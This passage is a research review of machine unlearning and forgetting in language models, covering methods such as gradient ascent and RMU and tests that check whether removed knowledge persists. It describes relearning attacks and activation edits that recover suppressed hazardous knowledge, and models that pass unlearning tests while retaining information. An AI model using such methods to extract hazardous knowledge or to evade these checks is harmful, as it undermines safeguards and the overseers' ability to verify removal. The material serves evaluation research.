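*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of a model's answers or internal activity rarely check what the model saw in training. By training a model on invented facts, researchers can fully control what it sees and then watch the facts become inaccessible.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

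To find out what remained, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% when they did this 150 steps into the new training, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining did not cover the tested answers, so the model must still have stored them. They call such a loss "spurious forgetting" and explain it as a failure to apply stored facts to the task. De Hoz and colleagues used the same logic when they reminded rats with a platform in the wrong place.

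Some of these failures are superficial. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before further training but not after it. In 77% of these cases, the only problem with the new answer was that it had the wrong format or too many words. Showing the model four worked examples recovered 90% of the lost answers.

Palit and colleagues found that spurious forgetting can partly reverse on its own. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with A's answers drawn from one half of a list and B's from the other. They then trained it on facts about new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. A never appeared in training again during this time.

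They explain this with a simplified memory in which each fact has the key

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is the part all the keys share, e_i is specific to one fact, and α is how much the keys have in common. The specific parts hardly overlap, so the overlap between any two keys is about α. Learning a batch of new facts therefore moves the internal state for every old fact by about α times the average correction. At first these corrections all favour the half of the list that contains the new answers.

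Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 6, the best wrong answer in its own half scores 3, and the best answer in the other half scores 2. If the shift adds 5 to every answer in the other half, the answer that scored 2 now scores 7, and the model gives that wrong answer. But the right answer still leads its own half by 3 points, and the model will give it again if the shift goes away.

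In the simplified memory, the shift shrinks once the model has learned the new facts individually. This happens because a normalisation step keeps the size of each internal state fixed, so a large shared part leaves little room for the parts that distinguish one fact from another. But smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the shared part of the change in the model's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also trained new facts into OLMo 2 1B, a model that had learned from ordinary text. Its recall of old facts recovered by itself after training on invented people but not after training on real products. In both cases, removing a single direction from each change to the weights restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same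 size did nothing.

This is stronger evidence than a better cue can provide, because the researchers removed the obstacle without giving any information about the missing answers. It also separates two kinds of forgetting in one system. The collapse resembles a loss of retrieval strength, while the slow decline looks like damage to what is stored, which the Bjorks' theory does not allow for. These experiments do not show that human memory works the same way.

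An old answer can also survive after a model has learned a new answer to the same question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models 150 invented facts and then changed the answers. The models switched to the new answers when asked an open question. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they often still answered yes, and they accepted the new one too. Nothing in the training had marked the old answer as wrong.

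### Savings for invented facts

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured relearning directly, using 576 invented facts and a model with 1.5 billion weights. One fact was that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In one version of the training, the model learned this fact. In a control version, it read about Myrorak and about zoridium equally often but never saw the two linked. This control serves the same purpose as Nelson's reshuffled number-noun pairs. In a third version, the model learned that Myrorak's element was queltrium.

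Zhou then trained every version on the same series of other new facts. After 100 steps, the model relearned each original fact separately, and Zhou measured how quickly the odds of the right answer improved. For the final comparison, Zhou used 192 of the facts and repeated the training three times.

The model improved faster on previously learned facts than on the controls in all three repetitions. It showed no such advantage on facts for which it had first learned a wrong answer, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element does not seem to explain the savings.

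The model took just under four updates to learn a fact it had never seen. Facts it had learned before took about 0.69 fewer updates than the controls, a saving equal to about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact. This percentage is less certain than the basic result, because the new facts were a separate set, and in one of the three repetitions the margin of error included no saving.

The forgetting was also only partial. When relearning began, the odds of the right answer were still about 1.5 times as high for learned facts as for controls, so a single strength could explain the savings, as it could for Groninger and Groninger's students. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, but the adjustment depends partly on extrapolating to facts with no such difference.

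The savings stayed about the same from step 50 to step 250, while the learned facts' remaining advantage in the model's answers fell and then rose. If one strength determined both, they should have changed together. This hints at something like storage strength, though three repetitions with one small model could easily miss a gradual decline in the savings.

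## Suppression and removal as aims of machine unlearning

In the experiments on continual training, language models lost access to facts as a side effect of learning something else. In machine unlearning, a developer deliberately tries to make a model forget. Someone may have withdrawn consent for the use of their personal data, a publisher may object to the use of a book, or the model may hold too much information about making weapons. Researchers call the data the model should unlearn the *forget set* and the data it should keep the *retain set*.

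A developer cannot delete a document from a model as one deletes a row from a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can pick out the part of the weights that a particular document produced. The sure way to remove its influence is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This new model is the *retrained reference*, and cheaper methods try to imitate it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the goal as

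U(M, D_f) ≈ A(D_r)

where U is the unlearning method, M the original model, D_f the forget set, D_r the retain set and A the training procedure. The right-hand side is the retrained reference.

Retraining a large language model for every request would cost too much, so researchers rarely have a retrained model to use as a reference. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by using invented facts. They had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained an existing model on all of them. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. To build the reference, the researchers only had to train the same starting model on the remaining authors, because it had never read about any of the 200.

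They then compare how strongly the unlearned model and the reference favour wrong answers over a reworded correct one. They measure forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference in the answers, and two models can give similar answers with very different weights.

Some requests have no reference. In *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, Tan and Gong (2025) imagine a carmaker that wants an image-recognition model to forget a discontinued car. The carmaker has no access to the training data, and its request does not specify which pictures to leave out. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with Spiderman. A developer could retrain without the copyrighted images, but would also have to decide what to do with photographs of people in Spiderman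 costumes.

### Three ways to make a model unlearn

Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the training data. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) simply reversed this for the passages they wanted a model to forget. The method is called *gradient ascent*, and it minimises

L_GA = E[log π(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and E is the average over the forget set.

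The logarithm of an answer's probability has no lower limit. Cutting the probability from 10% to 1% lowers the logarithm by 2.3, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by another 2.3. The method therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models trained this way soon lose their general abilities and produce gibberish. Developers can stop training early or add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set.

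Zhang and colleagues' own method, *negative preference optimisation*, makes the push fade. It minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)]

where π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each answer pushes the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but the size of the push is multiplied by

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

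W starts at 1. If β is 1, W drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. As β approaches zero, W stays near 1 and the method turns into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under their method. This slower movement protects the model's other abilities, but it also means that unlearning nearly stops once an answer has become improbable, even if the weights still hold other information about it.

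A third family of methods changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to answer. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make models forget knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. In one version of their method, they recorded the activations for prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". They then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in the direction from expert to novice.

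The better-known version, representation misdirection for unlearning or RMU, uses a random direction instead. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, give its formula as

L_RMU = E_forget ‖h(x) − cu‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads text x, and h_ref(x) is the original model's activations at that layer. The random direction is u, c sets how far to push, and α weights the second term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless target, and the second keeps the activations for harmless text near their original values. Activations are larger in deeper layers, so a target of fixed size works poorly there. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that scales the target to the size of the original activations.

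### What a method intends and what it does

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their aim is removal or suppression. Removal means eliminating the information from the model, while suppression means keeping it out of the output even though it may still be in the model.

| Method | What it changes | Aim according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Weights, to make the answers improbable | Removal |
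| Negative preference optimisation | Weights, with a push that fades | Removal |
| Task arithmetic | Weights, by subtracting a change learned from a task | Removal |
| RMU | Weights, to scramble activations on the topic | Suppression |
| Refusal training | Weights, to produce "I don't know" | Suppression |
| Instructions or examples in the prompt | Only the input | Suppression |
| Blocking of forbidden words | Only the output | Suppression |

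The last two methods do not change the weights, so they cannot remove anything. For the others, the label does not reliably indicate the effect. Li and colleagues presented their method, RMU, as a way to remove hazardous knowledge so that even a user who got past the model's refusals would not find it, yet the survey lists RMU under suppression. They changed the weights of only three layers, so anything the other layers contribute to that knowledge must remain.

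Gradient ascent has the opposite problem. Its formula contains only the probability of the answer, which can fall whether the answer is lost or only blocked. The method is supposed to undo training, but it starts from the final weights, after the model has learned many other things that may depend on them. Ren and colleagues conclude that it in effect trains a model to make errors whenever it recognises material from the forget set. They know of no theory that guarantees removal from a large language model, and tests have often recovered the supposedly removed knowledge.

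A method meant to suppress information might also remove some by accident. Training a model on wrong answers could overwrite the right ones, much as extinction replaces learned elements in Estes's model. But Davidson and colleagues' models often still accepted an old answer after learning a new one, so a developer cannot rely on such training to remove the old answer.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without reference to anyone's intention. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the weights should look no different, apart from random variation in training, than if the true answer had been 1949. In symbols,

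I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that a model could not guess from its other knowledge.

Deeb and Roger's definition of unlearning is stricter than the survey's, which requires the model's outputs to be as close as possible to those of the retrained reference. A model that matched those outputs exactly while its weights still held every fact it was meant to forget would satisfy the survey's definition but not Deeb and Roger's.

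### Comparing unlearning with human forgetting

The Bjorks' retrieval strength and storage strength have rough counterparts in a model. Retrieval strength corresponds to the probability that the model gives an answer to a particular prompt, which also depends on the cue. Storage strength corresponds to the information that remains in the weights. Suppression would then lower only retrieval strength, while removal would lower both.

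Blocked and refused answers need separate treatment. If a filter deletes a telephone number after the model has written it, the model has still recalled the number, just as a person can remember a word but decide not to say it. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may also be able to recall the answer, because we cannot tell from the refusal how probable the right answer would be if the model had to give one.

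Some of the best evidence that a person still stores a forgotten item is that they relearn it faster than they would learn it for the first time, an effect called savings. Unlearning can be tested in the same way, by checking whether the model relearns the data faster than a model that never saw it can learn it. Relearning alone does not show that the data was still stored, because any working model can learn new facts.

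Suppose a model's score for an answer is a × b, where a and b are two of its weights. Before training, a is 1 and b is 0. Training raises them to 3 and 2, for a score of 6. A developer then suppresses the answer by setting b back to 0, which leaves a at 3. Both this model and one that never learned the answer now score 0. If one step of training changes each weight by 0.1 times its effect on the score, b rises by 0.3 in the suppressed model and by 0.1 in the other. Their scores become 0.9 and 0.1. The suppressed model starts relearning nine times as fast because part of the answer was still stored in a.

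Experiments confirm that the comparison matters. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for classifiers retrained without one of their ten classes. As expected, they recognised none of the examples from the missing class. After one kind of relearning attack, they got between 12% and 54% right, depending on the class. The same recovery in an unlearned model would therefore not be evidence of a hidden memory. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, call forgetting reversible if brief retraining nearly restores the original performance. When that retraining uses the forget set, a model that had never seen the data might count as "reversible" just because it learns quickly.

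A weaker kind of reminder reduces this problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) considers further training on harmless material that does not contain the target information. Ideally, a retrained reference model would not produce the information after such training, so if an unlearned model does, some of the information was probably still there. De Hoz and colleagues used a misplaced platform as the same kind of reminder for rats.

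If information has been removed, a model should relearn it no faster than the reference does, but relearning that slowly does not prove removal. Deeb and Roger point out that some methods deliberately make a model harder to train, so the model could keep the information and still relearn slowly. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a retrained reference over 50 updates and found that they regained less than the reference on one dataset and more on another. The models that regained less were not equivalent to the reference either, since an equivalent model would have relearned at the same rate.

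The comparison with human memory fails in several places. In the Bjorks' theory, storage strength never falls, but a developer can overwrite any of a model's weights, and setting them all to zero would destroy everything the model knew. Xu and colleagues also describe cases in which repeated unlearning ruined a model's performance and brief retraining could not restore it. Information was probably lost in these cases, although the damage may also have made the model worse at learning.

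Tan and Gong think selective unlearning would resemble human forgetting and might free capacity for new knowledge. On the Bjorks' account, however, people get the benefits of forgetting without deleting anything.

Researchers can also train a second model in the same way but without the forget set, whereas nobody can produce a person with the same past minus one experience. Nelson's reshuffled pairs and the Dutch controls in the adoption studies only approximate that comparison. Even for models the match is imperfect, because training involves chance, and two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently. A careful comparison therefore needs several retrained models.

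Researchers can both inspect and copy a model's weights, and copying may be the greater practical advantage. Testing a person changes her memory, but researchers can run each relearning test on a fresh copy of the model.

The last difference makes models harder to judge. Developers adjust unlearning methods until the model scores badly on questions about the forget set, whereas people do not usually forget things in order to do badly on a test. A low score after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence of loss than the same score after ordinary forgetting. If developers start to optimise against relearning tests as well, those tests will also become less informative.

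### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough when the developer controls the model that people use. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can reach a model only through the company's interface, where they see its outputs and probabilities but not its weights or activations. The company can add filters and correct failures as it finds them. It can also offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists or security researchers, which it could not do if it had removed the knowledge from its only copy. If customers can train the model further through the interface, the company has to repeat the unlearning before serving their versions.

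Unlearning should still meet a high standard when the knowledge is dangerous. Ren and colleagues consider suppression sufficient in many products if the model does not reproduce the information under expected use, but someone trying to build a weapon will also try other ways to extract it.

Some privacy complaints are also about what a system shows. Bogen and colleagues discuss a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Suppression is close to what that ruling required. Other complaints are about the use of a person's data in training, which hiding the output does not address. If a law requires a company to remove particular training data, Bogen and colleagues think methods without a guarantee of removal would probably not be enough.

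It is unsettled how far existing law requires this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, but lawyers and researchers still debate whether and how this right applies to a trained model. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which can be extended to 90. Even 90 days is very little time to retrain a large model. A filter can conflict with deletion, because the company may have to keep a person's telephone number to recognise and block it.

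Removal does not guarantee that the content will stay out of the model's output either. A retrained model may still produce a deleted telephone number because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. It may infer someone's illness from details in the prompt and what it has learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training pictures all had Creative Commons licences. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of the pictures were personal photographs that included him. A company that has to delete data and keep certain content from appearing may therefore need both removal and suppression.

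Suppression is least adequate when a developer releases the weights. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters, change its activations or train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the unlearning consists of a small module added to unchanged weights, a user can restore the original model by removing the module.

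## Tests for knowledge left in an unlearned model

Besides asking a model questions, anyone who has its weights can retrain it briefly, examine its internal activity, or compare it with a model that never saw the forget set. These tests can detect information that the model's answers no longer reveal, but some also indicate hidden knowledge where there may be none.

### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by measuring a model's accuracy before unlearning, after it, and after a brief retraining. They call the forgetting catastrophic if accuracy drops sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set. They call it reversible if retraining brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level. They give no exact thresholds for either category.

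The table shows an example of each kind. The model had 6 billion weights and was supposed to forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. Its accuracy was originally 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Kind of forgetting | Unlearning | Forget set after unlearning | Retain set after unlearning | Retrained on | Forget set after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes, one request | 71.0% | 58.5% | Forget set | About 77% |
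| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, small updates | 16.8% | 14.4% | Forget set | 80.8% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, large updates | 0.0% | 0.0% | Forget set | 2.1% |
| Irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent on selected weights, 50 requests | 37.8% | 55.9% | Part of the retain set | 46.9% |

A single unlearning request produced little targeted forgetting to reverse. Gradient ascent with a penalty lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on the forget set and by 7.0 on the retain set, so it damaged both about equally. Training on random labels had lowered accuracy only to between 74% and 78%, and accuracy was also about 77% after retraining.

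Developers would like forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. Xu and colleagues found such forgetting, which they call "seemingly irreversible", only when they left the forget set out of the retraining data. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

In several runs, retraining on the forget set raised accuracy above its original level, to as much as 83.8%. Recovering hidden knowledge should not, by itself, take a model past its original accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by retraining may improve the model's internal representations, but the gain may simply come from seeing the same text again. Because they measure recovery against the original model rather than one that never saw the forget set, we cannot tell how much of it was new learning.

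Their experiments with other data are more informative. They took a model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero and retrained it on as much unrelated text as the forget set contained. Accuracy rose to 65.7%, although the unrelated text could not have taught the missing abstracts. However, this model had also lost most of its general abilities, and a model that has regained its command of English and programming languages can probably predict much of an abstract or program it has never seen.

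Better cues (reworded prompts and worked examples from the forget set) left the same model's accuracy at 0.03% or less. When category names don't help a person recall words, the words may be gone. This model, however, was too damaged to use any cue, and a brief retraining brought its accuracy back to 78.2%.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a control missing from earlier tests. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. They also trained a new network, from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way.

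All three models now responded to Korean like a model that had never learned it. When Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

This is close to the Bjorks' example of an old address and a recent one that are equally hard to recall until a reminder makes one easier to recall than the other. The models gave nearly the same outputs before relearning, so the difference must have come from their weights.

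The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text as the oracle, so it might have been better prepared to learn any second language. Training all three models on a third language would test this. The arithmetic experiment largely avoids the problem, because its oracle trained for the same number of steps, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division. But both experiments concern broad skills, and a single fact, such as a telephone number, might leave a much fainter trace. Zhou found only a modest saving in an experiment with invented facts.

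The new network learned only from the oracle's outputs, so it could not inherit anything hidden in the bilingual model's weights. This suggests a way to remove information. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed a skill with ordinary unlearning methods and trained another new network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The copy relearned the skill much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never had it.

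Copying a model into a new network is expensive. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model, with weights

θ = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The more of the old weights the researchers discarded, the slower the relearning and the more training the copy needed. At its strongest, this method matched retraining from scratch with 60% to 80% of the computation. It worked less cleanly on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model that was supposed to forget hazardous knowledge. There it also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by an average of 4.88%.

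Some newer tests include the comparison with a retrained reference in the score. *Source-Free Class Relearning* subtracts the reference's recovery from the unlearned model's and reports only the excess. A positive excess may only mean that the model's internal representation still separates the forgotten class from the others, so it does not prove that the model memorised particular training images.

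Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue more generally that some evaluations put so much new information into a model that they teach it the answers again. They recommend tests that add as little information as possible.

### The wording of the reminder

Retraining on harmless text avoids teaching the model the answer, but the result depends heavily on the text. An earlier benchmark found that models recovered more when the text was closer in topic to the forgotten material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, this was largely because the sets of text differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. When models trained for the same number of steps and were compared by their best score at any step, most of the advantage disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless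 filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

The same paper then compared the effects of topic and wording, using the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. The models had to forget the full names of certain authors. One set of retraining questions was about those authors but did not ask for their names, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another set asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. The similarly worded questions consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one case, the questions about the forgotten authors restored no names even after many training steps, while the similarly worded ones restored names after a few.

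The questions about the right authors contained the missing names but helped less than questions without them. This is good evidence that the names were still in the weights, because a model is unlikely to guess the full name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a birthplace and a date. It also suggests that unlearning had mainly blocked one form of question. A tester who retrained the model only on related facts might have wrongly concluded that the names were gone.

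The researchers also reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, and the models then recovered much less. This may have either removed more of the information or blocked more ways of asking for it.

### Reading and restoring internal features

Researchers can also look for forgotten information without retraining the model. They can train a probe to read the information from the model's activations, or change the activations and see whether the answer returns. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, though the model may not use it. If changing the activations restores the answer, the later layers can still produce it from the changed activations, but the change itself may have supplied the missing information.

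Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, changed the activations of image classifiers that were supposed to forget one class, such as birds. They compared 12 methods, counting retraining on the other classes as one. To find the features most specific to birds, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. For each image, they then changed the value of those features to

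h = h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned)

With α = 1, this would copy the original model's value. They used α = 10, which goes far beyond it. For example, a feature with a value of 3 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one is set to 21.

Most of the methods had reduced accuracy on birds to zero or close to it. When the researchers changed the features in the deepest layer they tested, accuracy rose above 80% for eight of the 12 methods. They concluded that most methods suppress a class without deleting it.

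But retraining was one of the eight methods, and accuracy for the retrained model rose from 0% to 99.4%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. The retrained model started from a network that had already learned from a huge collection of images, including birds. Alternatively, the test may have supplied the answer, because the restored values came from the original model's response to the same picture and were strongly amplified. Experiments that reactivate labelled engram cells in mice have a similar limitation.

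Accuracy on pictures of birds also cannot reveal false alarms. A change that made the classifier call every picture a bird would score 100%.

One method, which resets some of the network's layers, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues take this as effective deletion, but earlier layers might still produce the old features while the reset layers are unable to use them.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, checked for false alarms in a much simpler network. It squeezes 16 features into four numbers, h, and then reconstructs the features as

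x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

where U holds the output weights, b is a set of constants called biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. They trained the network to stop reporting one feature, B, which shared its direction in h with another feature, A, but had the opposite sign.

Before any repair, the network's output ranked inputs containing B above inputs without it 50.5% of the time, or about chance. Restoring one bias to its old value raised this to 81.5%. The training had pushed B's score below zero, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero, but the score before ReLU was still higher when B was present. The recovery was only partial, since with a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the network detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

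Ignoring the minus sign on B's score also made the output larger but did not recover B. The network reported B more strongly for inputs that contained only A, and it ranked inputs in the right order just 15.9% of the time. A test that used only inputs containing B could have made this look like recovery.

In these experiments, the researchers froze the part of the network that produces h, so the information about B was certain to survive there. When they let that part change during unlearning, restoring the bias no longer helped, and the score of a simple probe for B dropped from 86.7% to 51.1%. More flexible probes still found some information about B, so a failed probe, like a failed recall, may only mean that the test was too weak.

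Samanta and colleagues also found that training the other 15 outputs could weaken B's signal even when the training did not penalise B. New learning can therefore damage what a network stores as well as block access to it, as Melton and Irwin proposed for human memory in 1940.

### Distance from a retrained reference

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught each of nine small language models two groups of invented facts, then unlearned one group by several methods. They compared each unlearned model with a reference retrained in the same way but without the facts to be forgotten.

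They measured how far each model's output probabilities were from the reference's, with zero meaning identical. Methods that restored earlier values, either by pulling the answers back towards the base model's probabilities or by subtracting a learned change from the weights, ended at a distance of about 2 to 4. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation ended at about 5 to 7 for the same amount of forgetting. Yang and Yeung call these two suppression methods, although the survey by Ren and colleagues lists their aim as removal.

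The suppression methods gave the forgotten answers a lower probability than the reference model did, which had never learned them. This does not make the methods safer, because the unusually low probability shows that the weights still contain information about which answer was true.

A short distance from the reference model can also be misleading. Yang and Yeung had measured it with the same wordings they used in training. When they reworded the questions, models that had seemed close enough to the reference still favoured the forgotten answers by an average of 2.82 nats over the level expected for facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. One of the restoring methods, pulling answers back towards the base model, also often failed this check. The same method could therefore seem to remove knowledge on one test and only suppress it on another.

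Damage to the whole model can also look like forgetting. Suppose a base model has a loss of 8 on each of two invented facts, where a higher loss means a less probable answer. Training on the first fact lowers its loss to 2. Unlearning then damages the whole model and raises both losses by 5, to 7 and 13. The first fact's loss is nearly back to 8, so it seems almost forgotten. But its loss is still 6 lower than that of the second fact, which the model never learned. Yang and Yeung therefore compare forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned, and measure how far the results for each differ from the base model's.

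This comparison needs enough facts. With four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70. The threshold for failing a model was 1/400, to allow for testing up to 20 unlearned models at once, so no model could have failed, however much it remembered. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the lowest possible p-value was 1/4,845, and 498 of 820 models failed.

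Passing the tests was weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed. Only 28% of the models that passed were as close to the never-learned level as two separately retrained models typically are to each other. Some models deliberately built to deceive the tests also passed. One that only lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount passed every output-based test in 12 of 45 trials.

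Models with similar outputs can also differ in their internal activity. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned image classifiers with a group of retrained ones, so that ordinary variation between training runs isn't mistaken for leftover knowledge. Many unlearned models fell outside the group's range even when their outputs suggested successful forgetting. They deviated more on the images they were supposed to keep than on those they were supposed to forget, so a large deviation partly reflects damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep.

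Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, give another reason why distance from a retrained model is not the same as leftover knowledge. They prove that retraining without even a tiny part of the training data can produce a model with a feature the original never learned. In their example, the deleted data contradict a useful pattern, so the original model relies on a shortcut, while the retrained model learns the pattern. An unlearned model that lacks the pattern would differ from the retrained model even if it retained nothing from the deleted data.

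Two models with identical outputs but different features can provably disagree after a single training step. In experiments on eight unlearning methods, a mismatch in features predicted how far a model would depart from the reference model during relearning.

But one of their comparisons shows that a model can be close to the retrained model without having forgotten anything. They tested the models on a new task, pictures of flowers, and measured how many of the retrained model's features were missing from each. The original model, which had not unlearned anything, was missing the fewest, with a score of 0.049 compared with 0.050 to 0.160 for the unlearned models. The measure is useful for finding damage, but a low score alone cannot show that the forgotten data is gone.

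### Forecasting what will return

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity can predict how easily it could recover forgotten knowledge, so that a developer wouldn't have to retrain it to find out. The study examined 398 publicly available models, made with eight unlearning methods, that were supposed to have forgotten the same invented authors.

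Their measure, J-Access, translates activity in the middle and later layers into the words it would push the model to produce. It uses only questions for which the model does not give the forgotten answer. If a word from the answer is among the ten strongest at any point, the answer counts as accessible inside the model. The score is

J-Access = (A − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

where each A is the share of questions with an accessible answer. If the share is 50% in the original model, 10% in the retrained reference and 38% in the unlearned model, the score is 0.7. Subtracting the reference's share matters, because some of these words would turn up in any model.

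The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more internal access than the reference. Models trained to say "I don't know" in a straightforward way had a median of 1.00, so by this measure they had not moved towards the reference at all. The median for negative preference optimisation was 0.00.

Song and colleagues then retrained some of the models on questions about a subset of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about others. They retrained the reference model in the same way and subtracted its gain. This method avoids teaching the tested answers and accounts for ordinary new learning, so it is a much better relearning test than retraining on the whole forget set.

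Models with higher J-Access recovered more (rank correlation 0.35) and needed fewer training steps to do so (−0.70). A version of the measure that covered more of the words in each answer did better, with a correlation of 0.71 among models made with the same method. However, the correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, which are the models whose recovery a developer would most need to predict.

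J-Access could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 50% to 56% of the time. The probability the model assigned to the answer before retraining was a slightly better predictor, at 58%. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a pathway shared by many facts, so reopening it for some authors also helps recover facts about others. Palit and colleagues found a similar shared obstacle in continual training. But J-Access may also have predicted poorly because it is too noisy for single facts.

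The measure agreed fairly well with an independent one that copies activations between models to test how deep the unlearning goes. The correlation was −0.72, negative as expected, so rankings on one explain about half of the variation in rankings on the other. Models that the independent test rated as deeply unlearned recovered almost nothing, with recovery rates of 2.5% and 0% for two methods, compared with 80% and 69.5% for models rated as shallow. Song and colleagues did not report general ability scores for the models that recovered 0%, so damage to those models could explain some of their resistance.

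A final experiment made a low J-Access score one of the goals of unlearning. With the strongest penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The independent measure hardly changed. The knowledge remained but had become harder to detect with this test, so a developer who wants to rely on such a test has to keep it out of the training.
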